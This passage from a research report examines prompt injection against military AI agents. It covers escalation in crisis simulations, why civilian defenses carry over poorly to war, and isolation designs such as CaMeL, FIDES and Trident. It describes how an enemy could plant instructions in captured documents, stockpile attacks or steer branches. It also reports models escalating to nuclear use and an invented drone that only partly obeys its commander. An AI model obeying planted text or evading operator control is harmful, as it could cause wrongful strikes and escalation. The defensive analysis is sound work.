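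*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing inputs controlled by an enemy. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, then replaced 20% to 80% of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. This tested deception with false data rather than prompt injection. In a related test that removed facts, the models' decisions became much worse. The changes were random, whereas an enemy would choose the facts that mattered most, so a real deception might do as much damage with fewer changes.

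Even with the original facts, compliance with the law of war varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92.0% of the legal constraints in the scenarios, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied with 31.0%. Compressing the smaller model to save memory reduced its score to 7.5%. Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to recognize a constraint rather than knowingly breaking it. Suppressed warnings are therefore a particular concern, because a model can't account for a school that its input doesn't mention. The percentages call for some caution because three language models did the scoring, using experts' checklists, and all three were also among the models tested.

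Crisis simulations look at a later step, when models choose how a country should act. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, models played eight countries in scenarios that began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now obsolete, and the study tested their general tendencies, not their response to planted inputs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also studied general tendencies, comparing how often models chose civilian and dual-use targets in a simulated conflict.

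In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At random moments, the software caused an "accident" by replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. It disclosed the accident to that model but showed the opponent only the action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the crises. In two crises, an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice of a lesser nuclear step into all-out nuclear war.

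Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Time pressure also seemed to increase escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, though Payne cautions that the scenarios differed in other ways that may explain part of the gap.

Payne did not test an adversary's inputs either. The accidents are still a rough stand-in for a hijacked agent, because in both cases a country does something its leaders didn't choose. The deadline result also suggests a possible attack, in which planted text makes an agent believe time is running out. That is speculation, and human leaders might behave quite differently from the models.

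### How an attempt to cause delay could escalate

Suppose an attacker wants to slow an army's response by a few hours and plants text to make a network-defense agent delay some messages. The agent instead treats the message server as infected and disconnects it, which also cuts off a warning radar. Commanders lose the radar feed during a crisis, and the loss could look like a malfunction, limited sabotage or the start of an attack.

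The commanders might respond even if they thought an attack was unlikely. Let $L$ be the cost of waiting during a real attack and $C$ the cost of responding to a false one. A leader who wants the lowest expected cost responds when the probability of an attack is greater than

$$\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If $L$ is nine times $C$, the threshold is 10%. With nuclear weapons, responding by mistake could be at least as bad as waiting during a real attack, which would raise the threshold to 50% or more. Hershkovitz warns that misplaced confidence in machine-generated intelligence can also cause escalation. An agent that reported an attack as near certain could push commanders' estimates past either threshold.

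In Payne's simulations, one side knew that its action was an accident. An injection could leave both sides unaware that an action was accidental. If a hijacked agent sent a surveillance drone across a border, the other country would see a deliberate provocation, while the drone's owner might assume that an operator had made a mistake. If the owner then sincerely denied any hostile intent, the other country might think it was lying.

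An investigator might trace the agent's action to text planted on a particular web page but still not know who wrote it. The author could be anyone, including a third country imitating the expected enemy.

The attacker also can't be sure what the agent will do, because outsiders usually can't see the agent's orders, tools and other inputs. An attack that fails at its intended purpose can still have a serious effect. In a simulation by Nagaraja and colleagues, for example, a false fault report kept a robot from doing its job.

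Conventional cyberweapons have also spread further than their makers intended. CNAS gives the example of Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian centrifuges but infected computers in 150 countries. Safeguards in its code prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, spread beyond Ukraine and caused $10 billion in damage. An attacker using prompt injection can tell the agent to stop after one action, but nothing forces the agent to obey, and it may ignore that limit just as it ignored its operator's instructions.

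### Would an enemy consider it worth trying?

Existing checks are a good reason to doubt that one injection would cause a wrongful strike. A planned strike usually involves several people and more than one source of intelligence, and the Pentagon has promised that Agent Network will leave decisions to commanders. If two checks each caught 80% of false targets independently, only 4% would get past both. The Patriot and Minab cases show that checks can fail even when no enemy is trying to defeat them, but they don't show how often. People may catch many errors for every failure that is publicized.

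The attacker also can't be sure of benefiting. It may never learn whether the text worked, and an army that plants false targets on its own territory risks its own civilians. A missile or an ordinary decoy might achieve the same aim more predictably. This objection is weaker when the attacker wants to hide an ambush, because suppressing a warning clearly helps and planting a page takes little effort. Civilian deaths can also bring political gains. At the Security Council in November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations condemned the American and Israeli use of AI.

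Fear of retaliation should deter some governments from such attacks, especially in peacetime. It deters them less if they expect to go unidentified, and a country already at war may have little more to fear. Deterrence is probably strongest against a false provocation aimed at a nuclear power, since the attacker could be among the victims of the resulting war.

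## Why do civilian defenses carry over poorly to war?

Companies protect AI agents by training the model on known attacks, filtering what it reads, labeling outside text, limiting its sources and watching for new kinds of attack. A military that buys a commercial model can get much of this protection too. But these defenses work best when most incoming material is harmless, attackers have modest means, victims can recover from a loss, and the agent stays in contact with its vendor. An agent that reads captured papers near the front might operate under none of these conditions.

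### Training on known attacks

Developers train models to resist injection by attacking the models during training. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognizing and refusing them, even when they look authoritative or urgent. OpenAI trains an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures. According to the technology site ITPro, OpenAI then trains new versions of its agent against the best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still work.

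Civilian defenses rely on future attacks resembling those the developer has already found. That is a reasonable expectation for criminals, who tend to reuse whatever works on many victims. A state has the resources to look for new attacks, and it could train its own automated attacker to find them.

A vendor might notice someone practicing injections through its online service, but not an enemy practicing on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, as Gray Swan's contest showed, so the enemy doesn't have to practice on the model the target uses. A captured drone or laptop that runs its model on board would be even more useful, because it might contain the exact model and the operator's instructions. There is no public evidence that any military has rehearsed this way.

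A state can also save its best attack for the day of an invasion. Criminals have to use an attack to profit from it, and each use gives developers a chance to find it and train against it. Waiting carries a risk for the attacker, since a routine model update may break the attack by accident. Suppose each monthly update has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that the attack still works after a year is

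$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28.$$

If the enemy had five such attacks and updates broke them independently, the chance that at least one survived would be

$$1-(1-0.28)^5 \approx 0.81.$$

Frequent updates therefore wear down a stockpile of attacks, but slowly. A unit that can't receive updates doesn't get even that benefit.

### Filters and captured papers

A classifier is a separate model that inspects text before the agent reads it and flags anything that looks like an injection. *BrowseSafe* (2025) describes PromptGuard-2, a family of classifiers trained on both harmless and malicious text. These models have 22 million to 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so they can screen a lot of text with little compute. Some developers also run classifiers on the agent's output and the model's internal activity, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* by the Frontier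 Model Forum, an industry group.

How well a filter protects an agent depends heavily on how much of the incoming material is hostile. The table compares 10,000 ordinary documents with 10,000 captured ones, using a hypothetical filter that misses 2% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents.

| | Ordinary documents | Captured documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share containing an injection | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
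| Expected injections | 0.1 | 100 |
| Expected misses | 0.002 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one miss | 0.2% | 87% |
| Expected false alarms | 100 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but it misses a thousand times as many injections in the captured papers. To reduce the expected misses there to 0.002, it would have to miss one injection in 50,000 instead of one in 50.

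An injection that the filter misses succeeds only if the agent obeys it. If the agent obeyed 1% of the injections that got through, an army would see one hijacking for every 50 collections of this size. The rate may be higher, because an injection that looks enough like ordinary paperwork to pass the filter may also be more likely to work on the agent. An enemy that had practiced against the filter would also push the miss rate above 2%.

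The last row of the table favors the military. About half the alarms on captured papers are real, so analysts have good reason to take them seriously, while someone screening ordinary documents would soon learn to ignore them. But analysts can't delete flagged pages the way a mail program deletes spam, because a page that contains an injection may also contain real intelligence. Someone would have to read the roughly 200 flagged pages, which is manageable if the unit can spare an analyst.

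### Marked text and trusted sources

Marking alters text from outside sources so that the model can identify its source. For example, software might put an unusual symbol between the words of every retrieved page, and the operator would tell the model never to follow instructions in text containing that symbol.

Marking outside text with a symbol suits an assistant that takes orders from its user and looks up facts elsewhere. If an agent were reading a crate of captured documents, every page would have the symbol, so the symbol couldn't help it tell a planted page from a genuine one. Marking may still help the agent ignore blunt commands in the documents, though models track source labels only weakly.

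Lists of trusted sources work by excluding everything else. The Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted tools, as well as link checks that stop an agent from automatically opening a web address that isn't already in a public index. If an agent has just written a secret into an address, that address won't be in any index, so such a check could block thefts like EchoLeak.

Unvetted tools are dangerous. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, cites a security firm's search of an open marketplace for agent add-ons. The firm found 824 malicious or unauthorized add-ons among about 10,700, or nearly 8%.

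Lists of approved sources carry over poorly to war, although lists of approved tools and destinations should carry over well, since an army can decide which software its agents use and where they may send data. The Forum suggests that an email agent might process messages only from trusted senders, but the same rule would block the captured documents that an agent in document exploitation has to read. An agent that searches public sources could stick to established news sites, but it would then miss local posts that might report a troop movement first.

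### Vendor monitoring and quick fixes

Vendors watch for attacks on their products and update their defenses when they find one. Fortune reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. That December, OpenAI said it had updated its browser agent with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards because its internal testers had found a new class of injections.

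Monitoring works best against campaigns, in which an attacker tries similar attacks on many victims and the vendor can use the first few cases to protect everyone else. A state attacking one headquarters may use an injection only once. The vendor may also not see the attack, because a military has good reason not to let a company watch what agents do on its classified network. The military would then have to do the monitoring itself or share carefully chosen records.

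Deployed units may lose contact entirely. The House Armed Services Committee, in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, noted that enemies target communications infrastructure and asked the Pentagon for a strategy to field AI, including agents, that works without a constant connection. An agent that runs offline for weeks can miss security fixes during that time. Its hardware may also limit it to a smaller model, and several of the small models in the tests above were easy to hijack.

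Fixing a vulnerability quickly after an attack also does little for the first victim. A company can often restore deleted files or compensate a customer, but an army can't undo an ambush, and once an enemy has learned where a headquarters is, the only remedy is to move it. Anthropic called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" for an agent that browses the web, and that rate is much harder to accept when a single success could kill people.

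### Advantages that a military has

Militaries can protect agents in ways that most companies can't. Closed networks make it harder for an enemy to plant text or receive stolen data, although captured documents still bring hostile text onto them. Security clearances and monitored accounts reduce the risk of direct injection because fewer strangers can give the agent instructions.

Authenticating messages helps protect against fake orders. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the message, and the receiver's software checks it. Changing even one letter of the message makes the check fail. Ordinary code does the checking, so persuasive wording has no effect. A planted page that claims to come from headquarters would have no valid signature, so software could refuse to treat it as an order.

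A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true or safe. If an injection hijacks an agent authorized to sign reports, the agent's false reports will pass the signature check. Signatures also don't help an agent identify which captured papers are genuine, because the enemy has no reason to sign its papers so that an opposing army can verify them.

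Armed forces also have trained red teams, which could test agents using secret attack methods and real operational data that companies can't access.

The military's greatest advantage may be its power to forbid a use. A commander can order that no agent reading captured papers may send messages outside the intelligence cell. A software company would lose customers if it banned agents from both reading untrusted documents and sending messages, because that combination is useful. But a ban works only if someone knows which agents exist and what they can access, which is hard on GenAI.mil, where staff build their own agents.

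### DARPA's SABER program

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to build an AI red team for battlefield systems. According to DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), researchers have shown since 2014 that they can manipulate AI by controlling its inputs, but usually in simulations or tidy physical tests. The agency therefore considers the security risks of AI on a real battlefield "largely unknown". SABER covers autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

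The test systems include a ground vehicle with color cameras and lidar (laser distance sensing) and a drone with color and thermal cameras. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA told applicants that the red team must consider effects on several sensors at once. Attacking several sensors at once is a harder test than fooling one camera, and it would show how much protection comes from checking one sensor against another.

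DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about the systems. This could help show how much worse attackers do when they know less about their target, a question the public injection tests leave open. The team will include specialists in hacking and in deceptive physical objects. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the program, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine such methods to cause harm on the battlefield.

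SABER's published aims don't include language-model agents that sort documents or draft target lists. Its methods could be used on these agents, but its results may not apply to them, because fooling a vehicle's sensors is a different task from getting an agent to follow a planted instruction.

### American rules on AI security

Congress sets many of the Pentagon's rules in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt an AI security policy that covers "adversarial prompt injection", among other threats. It also requires standards for testing and monitoring, and a report on gaps in current security by August 31, 2026. The report was still pending in early August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Neither the policy nor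 the report appears to be public.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds a security framework for AI that the Defense Department buys. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the department must make the framework binding on contractors by writing it into its contracting rules. *Section 1515* (2025) requires military cybersecurity training to cover AI threats within a year, and *Section 1533* (2025) sets up a team to assess major AI systems by 2028.

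These rules are better than none, but they leave the hard decisions to the Pentagon. Section 1512 sets no limit on how often an injection may succeed before an agent becomes unacceptable, and it doesn't specify which agents may read hostile material. It directs the department to adopt frameworks that industry recognizes, but FDD argues that the main federal standards are designed for software that only executes predefined instructions. In early 2026, the government's standards institute was still writing security controls for agents.

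The Pentagon's strategy favors speed. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The board can't waive Section 1512 itself, but it might be able to waive individual rules in the policy that Section 1512 requires. The memorandum does not mention prompt injection.

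Even so, the 30-day goal could improve security. Newer models often resist injection better, and frequent updates can break attacks an enemy has saved. But frequent updates also leave less time for testing, and a model that is safer in the vendor's tests could still fail on captured documents.

Proposals for the 2027 act would address part of this conflict. A May 2026 text from a House Armed Services Committee panel keeps the 30-day goal but requires adversarial testing. It would also create a central program for reporting AI incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and protect people who report them in good faith from retaliation. The program could help one unit learn about an injection that another had already found.

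The same text would require the department to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and write rules for AI that influences decisions about using force. Those rules would probably cover Agent Network's target options even though the agents don't fire weapons. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but it had not become law by early December.

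### Should agents read hostile material in war at all?

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute concluded that agents are unfit for national security work after their Friendly Fire experiment, in which coding agents ran a malicious program during a security check. They advise against any agent that reads untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if people use its output "to inform security and safety-critical decisions". The last condition would rule out even an agent that only summarized captured papers for an intelligence officer.

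The best argument that civilian defenses carry over poorly to war is that the weakness lies in the design of current models, so more training lowers the success rate of attacks but doesn't remove the flaw. A determined enemy needs only one injection that works. The supporting experiment is narrower than this conclusion because it tested only two coding agents that could run commands, and it shows little about how often a summarizer would fail.

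Vendors largely accept that they can't fully prevent prompt injection. Anthropic writes that protection inside the model will never be fully effective and can't stand alone. OpenAI, quoted by Fortune in December 2025, compared injection to scams, which are also unlikely ever to disappear, and said that fast responses could keep reducing the risk. People can usually recover from being scammed, so the comparison is weakest where a loss would be permanent.

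Defense officials have mostly argued that the military should adopt AI quickly and secure it along the way. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, wants security to be part of the Pentagon's AI use from the start, CyberScoop reported. FDD makes a fuller case for managing the risk, though it is writing about federal agencies in general. It argues that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone let an agent do something it should never have been able to do. It therefore says designers should start by identifying unacceptable outcomes and make them impossible. FDD acknowledges that this works best for dangers designers can define in advance, and it recommends monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

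Refusing to use agents also carries risk. Suppose one page among 10,000 warns of an ambush. Analysts who have time to read only 500 pages, chosen at random, have a 5% chance of finding the warning. An agent that read everything might flag it 90% of the time. Even if an injection suppressed the warning in half of those cases, the agent would find it 45% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the agent would find the warning more often than the analysts under a wide range of assumptions.

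The calculation covers only missed warnings, though. A hijacked agent with the right tools can also leak secrets or send false reports to other units, which an unread page can't do. The case for using agents is therefore much stronger for a summarizer than for one that can message other units or query a classified database.

AI Now's objection still partly applies to the summarizer. Officers who know that 9,500 pages are unread have a reason to stay cautious about the road, but they may send the convoy if an agent reports that it has read all 10,000 pages and found no warning.

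## Can isolation keep a hijacked agent from doing harm?

An isolation architecture uses ordinary code outside the model to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Even if planted text makes the model request whatever the enemy wants, that code still decides which requests to carry out. The strictest designs can guarantee that planted text never adds an action to the agent's plan, but no design can guarantee that the facts the agent passes along are true. This is a serious gap for an agent that helps with targeting.

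### Least privilege and sandboxes

The simplest limit is to withhold tools, since an injection can turn any of them against the user, as Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* warns. Under least privilege, the operator gives the agent only the tools its task requires. An agent that only grades captured papers doesn't need email, and without an email tool it can't follow an injected instruction to email the database to a stranger.

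A sandbox does the same for programs the agent runs, by cutting them off from outside files and networks. Both limits take little effort to impose, and neither depends on the model's judgment. But they are coarse, since they can allow or block email entirely but can't filter out the particular emails that shouldn't be sent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can still leak data in a plausible message.

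Permitted actions can also add up to harm. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service over and over. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service down. Their software counts an agent's actions and compares the totals with those from similar past tasks. The idea goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

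On DTap, a benchmark covering 14 kinds of work, this software cut the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its own tasks under attack. That is a useful improvement, but about one attack in six still succeeded. Attackers who tailored their text to the defense succeeded more often, mostly by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. Restoring the original descriptions stopped nearly all of those attacks.

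### One model reads, another acts

Willison proposed a stronger separation in 2023. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes it, a privileged model has the tools and never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. The quarantined model might summarize a captured page, and ordinary code would store the summary under a label such as "summary 12". The privileged model can then use that label to include the summary in the daily report without reading it. An injection could take over the quarantined model and corrupt the summary, but it couldn't make that model call a tool.

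CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a fixed plan. It works in three steps:

1. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request, before the agent opens any untrusted material.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs a value from a document.
3. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call.

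For the captured crate, the program might grade each page, sort the list and send it to one named officer. A page containing an order to send files elsewhere can't add that step to the program. If the quarantined model also starts fresh on each page, the clerk's false cover note can affect the note's own grade but not the grades of the stamped pages after it. Like an agent without notes, though, the model then can't link names across pages unless the program provides for it.

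The guarantee covers which actions can run and under what conditions, but not the values that decide between them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there, and its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. Of the 109 test tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, the same agent with isolation completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

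Foerster and colleagues then put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program contained a routine step for closing cookie notices, so when the quarantined model reported the fake one, the program ran as written and the agent clicked on the ad. They call this "branch steering", and checks by a second model did not reliably stop it. A drone with a fixed plan to land on the first clear roof would be vulnerable in the same way to a sign that described a dangerous roof as safe.

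### Labels for secrecy and trust

Military computer security has had formal rules for such problems since the 1970s. The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrecy by barring a program from reading data above its clearance or writing what it has read to a less secret place. The Biba model protects integrity, meaning trustworthiness, by reversing these rules so that low-integrity data must not affect anything that requires higher integrity. *SPA* (2026) applies both models to language-model agents.

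The Bell-LaPadula model allows a captured page onto a secret network, because moving information to a higher classification reveals no secrets. The Biba model treats the same transfer as possible contamination. A data diode that only lets files in enforces Bell-LaPadula but not Biba.

To apply both, software gives every piece of data a label $(R, t)$, where $R$ is the set of people who may read it and $t$ is its level of trust. *APPA* (2026) combines two labels like this:

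$$(R_1, t_1) \wedge (R_2, t_2) = \big(R_1 \cap R_2,\ \min(t_1, t_2)\big).$$

Anything the agent makes from two sources is only as trustworthy as the less trusted one, and only people cleared for both may read it. Before each tool call, code can then check that any action with consequences relies only on trusted inputs and that any message goes only to people cleared to read its contents.

An operator can require both tests or accept either one. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to commands that an agent runs on a computer, explains that accepting either one can let data reach unauthorized readers, but only when no untrusted material could have influenced the decision. Under that rule, an agent could share a report with an ally before opening a captured page, but not afterward unless the ally was already cleared to read the whole report.

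Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), is the best-known system of this kind. It hides untrusted text from the planning model but lets that model ask a quarantined model narrow questions about the text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the planning model to act on it.

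Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. Hiding the text cut that to 21, and checking labels before each action cut it to zero. But without attacks, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, averaged over the four settings, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

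FIDES is also one of the few such designs to become a product. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. In the announcement's example, an instruction planted in a public bug report tricks an agent into opening a file of passwords. The file is labeled "private", so the software blocks the agent from posting its contents.

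If the developer forgets to label a tool, however, it counts as trusted and public. A military version should treat unlabeled tools as untrusted and confidential. Otherwise, one missing label on a feed of captured documents would switch off the protection without anyone noticing. No military is publicly known to use FIDES or CaMeL.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most AgentDojo tasks let an agent plan everything in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent finds out what to do next only as it works. With each of the four main models tested, CaMeL let no attack through but completed none of these tasks. Work on captured documents includes both kinds of task, since an agent can plan the grading in advance but can't plan how to follow up a name it hasn't seen yet.

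*Trident* (2026), published in November, tries to let an agent change its plan safely. It has a planner that never reads untrusted text, a reader without tools, and a third model that writes the permissions from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. The planner can learn about a document only through answers from a fixed list, and code charges each answer against a budget. Choosing one of $k$ answers costs $\log_2 k$ bits. If $\beta$ is the budget for answers and $\sigma$ the budget for reports on whether an action succeeded, an attacker can steer the agent into at most

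$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

different courses of action, with everything else held fixed. A computer proof checker confirmed this.

The bound is loose in practice. Typical runs on harder tasks used about 24 bits or more, which allows almost 17 million courses of action. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so Trident's good results came from the hidden text, the permissions and the user's review.

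The table shows results from the Trident tests with GPT-4.1. ReplanInject is a set of 45 tasks that Trident's developers wrote. In nearly all of them, the untrusted text determines part of the plan. All figures are for runs under attack, on the assumption that a person approves every request the software makes.

| Design | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that worked | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks that worked |
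|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

The designs that don't require anyone's approval stop almost every attack but complete few of the harder tasks. Trident completes far more of these tasks but still fails on nearly half. It does worst when the user simply tells the agent to follow a document's instructions, because a planted instruction then looks just like the task.

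Trident's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and they used older models because newer ones resist the benchmark attacks. Even without a defense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in their AgentDojo test. The table is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a current agent would fail. On harder tasks, Trident costs 10 to 24 cents per task, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an undefended agent.

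CaMeL's results of zero successful attacks also depend on the test. On DTap, Du and colleagues found that 28.4% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 38.7% against no defense. CaMeL can block a harmful use of data only if a policy covers that use, which may explain some of the failures. An army that adopted such a design would have to write policies for its own tools, and its protection would depend as much on the quality of those policies as on the software.

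### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a much simpler guideline, the "Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, either by a person or through another reliable check. The rule resembles the three conditions for data theft but also covers harmful changes.

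The rule is a guideline for designers, so it has no attack success rate of its own. A designer who follows it must choose an ability for the agent to give up. The agent that reads the captured crate would have to lose either its access to the classified database or its ability to message other units. Staff with no programming experience, like many who build agents on GenAI.mil, could apply the rule in a few minutes.

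An agent with only two of the abilities can still do harm. One that reads captured papers and edits a shared map complies with the rule if its designer doesn't count the map as a sensitive system. A page planted among those papers could make the agent mark a field hospital as an enemy headquarters, even though it has no secrets to leak.

### A strike request based on a captured page

Suppose a captured page gives the coordinates of a rocket launcher, and an agent drafts a strike request from it. The agent also uses a map of friendly forces, a no-strike list and a record of available weapons. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, the request's level of trust is

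$$\min(0, 1, 1, 1) = 0.$$

The targeting system accepts only level 1 requests, so it blocks this one regardless of how confident the agent is or whether the page contains a planted instruction.

The request can go ahead only after an endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines endorsement as allowing selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a particular purpose. The rule might require a radar image from the past hour that shows a launcher within 50 meters of the coordinates. If one exists, software raises the coordinates to level 1 for this request only, and the rest of the page stays at 0. A human officer could also endorse the coordinates.

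Nearly all intelligence about an enemy is low in integrity, because the enemy writes the captured papers, talks on the intercepted radio and parks the vehicles that satellites photograph. Strictly speaking, the radar image should also be at level 0, because the enemy could have put a decoy in front of the radar. A system that followed Biba without exceptions would block almost every strike request, so the security of a usable system depends on its endorsement rule.

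Suppose an army captures 1,000 pages that each name a launcher site, and the enemy planted 100 of them to name false sites. Radar confirms 80% of the genuine sites and mistakenly confirms 5% of the false ones. The rule endorses 720 genuine sites and 5 false ones, so about 0.7% of the endorsed sites are false. If the enemy sets up decoys at half of the false sites, and radar confirms 80% of those, the rule endorses about 43 false sites, or 5.6% of all endorsed sites. These numbers are invented, but they show how cheap decoys could raise the share of false sites about eightfold even while the label-checking code worked perfectly.

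The choice of the second source also has to be independent of the captured page. If the page names a social media channel that tracks the launcher, the agent may look there for confirmation and find more material the enemy planted. Trident guards against a similar problem with email. If untrusted text could have affected which message a search returned, the software treats even that message's sender address as untrusted. For the strike request, a person or a fixed rule could choose the confirming source instead of the agent.

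A stricter rule would bar the agent from ever taking coordinates from a captured page. In Trident's main example, an email asks for payment of an invoice. The email can influence which of three approved suppliers gets paid, but the account number has to come from the company's own records. Similarly, a captured page could point to one of the sites that targeting staff had already verified, but it could not supply the location. This would stop invented targets, though the page could still direct the agent to the wrong verified site. It would also prevent the agent from proposing a site that nobody knew about, and finding such sites is a large part of the reason for reading captured papers.

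### Interlocks on weapons

An interlock is a check that a machine must pass before it acts, regardless of what requested the action. The table shows how interlocks could limit a future agent with access to weapons.

| Interlock | How it works | What it could prevent | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed geographic limits | The weapon's controller rejects any aim point outside an area set before the mission | A strike on a distant city | Who is inside the area |
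| Typed commands | The controller accepts fields such as coordinates and time, and rejects free text | A planted instruction passed along with the request | Whether the coordinates belong to a launcher or a school |
| Separate release authority | The agent can draft a request, but another person or system has to release the weapon | An agent firing on its own | Facts that the request leaves out |

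The United States has separated release authority in this way for decades. Many of its nuclear weapons have had locks, called permissive action links, that prevent arming without a code held elsewhere.

Interlocks are strong because they are simple. Persuasive wording has no effect on a comparison between two sets of coordinates, and engineers can test such a comparison far more thoroughly than a language model. But an interlock depends on its inputs. If a drone calculates its position from faked satellite-navigation signals, it may cross a boundary while its software still places it inside.

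Geographic limits help least against an attacker who wants a strike near the fighting. Limiting strikes to a 10-by-10-kilometer area within a 100-by-100-kilometer region would exclude 99% of random locations, but an enemy who knew where the battle was would choose a location inside the area. Limits that allowed an attack on the military complex in Minab might also have included the school beside it, unless someone had marked the school separately as off limits.

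An interlock can also limit a series of actions. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call $a_j$ gets a score $\iota(a_j)$ from 0 to 1 for how hard it would be to undo, and the agent has to stop for new authorization when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j) \ge I_B,$$

where $I_B$ is a limit set by the commander. This would help against many small steps that together commit a force to something nobody approved. It would do little against a single wrong strike that fits within the budget.

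Sahoo illustrates the proposal with an invented mission in which false sensor data leads three of eight surveillance drones to infer that there is a valuable target near a river crossing. The commander tells all the drones to ignore it. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Software outside the drones then restricts them to actions they can undo, and the commander resets that drone's beliefs. The scenario is plausible, but Sahoo has not tested the system.

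### False coordinates are still valid data

The designs above can stop planted text from turning a grading task into a strike request. They are much weaker when the task already includes a strike request and the planted text supplies its coordinates, because a false grid reference has the right format, goes in the right field and may fall inside the permitted area.

Trident's budgets count only what the planner learns, so they don't cover a set of coordinates that passes from the reader to a tool without the planner seeing it. A policy can restrict values passed this way, for example by capping a payment, but Trident's developers acknowledge that it "does not judge whether content is true". Trident also doesn't stop an attack that only produces a misleading summary, because that requires no forbidden action.

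Isolation therefore pushes the enemy away from prompt injection and toward deceiving the agent with false data. This helps the defender, because a lie about one location can do less harm than control of an agent with access to messages and secrets. But the army still has the old problem of deciding whether to believe a captured document.

### Flaws and pressure to loosen limits

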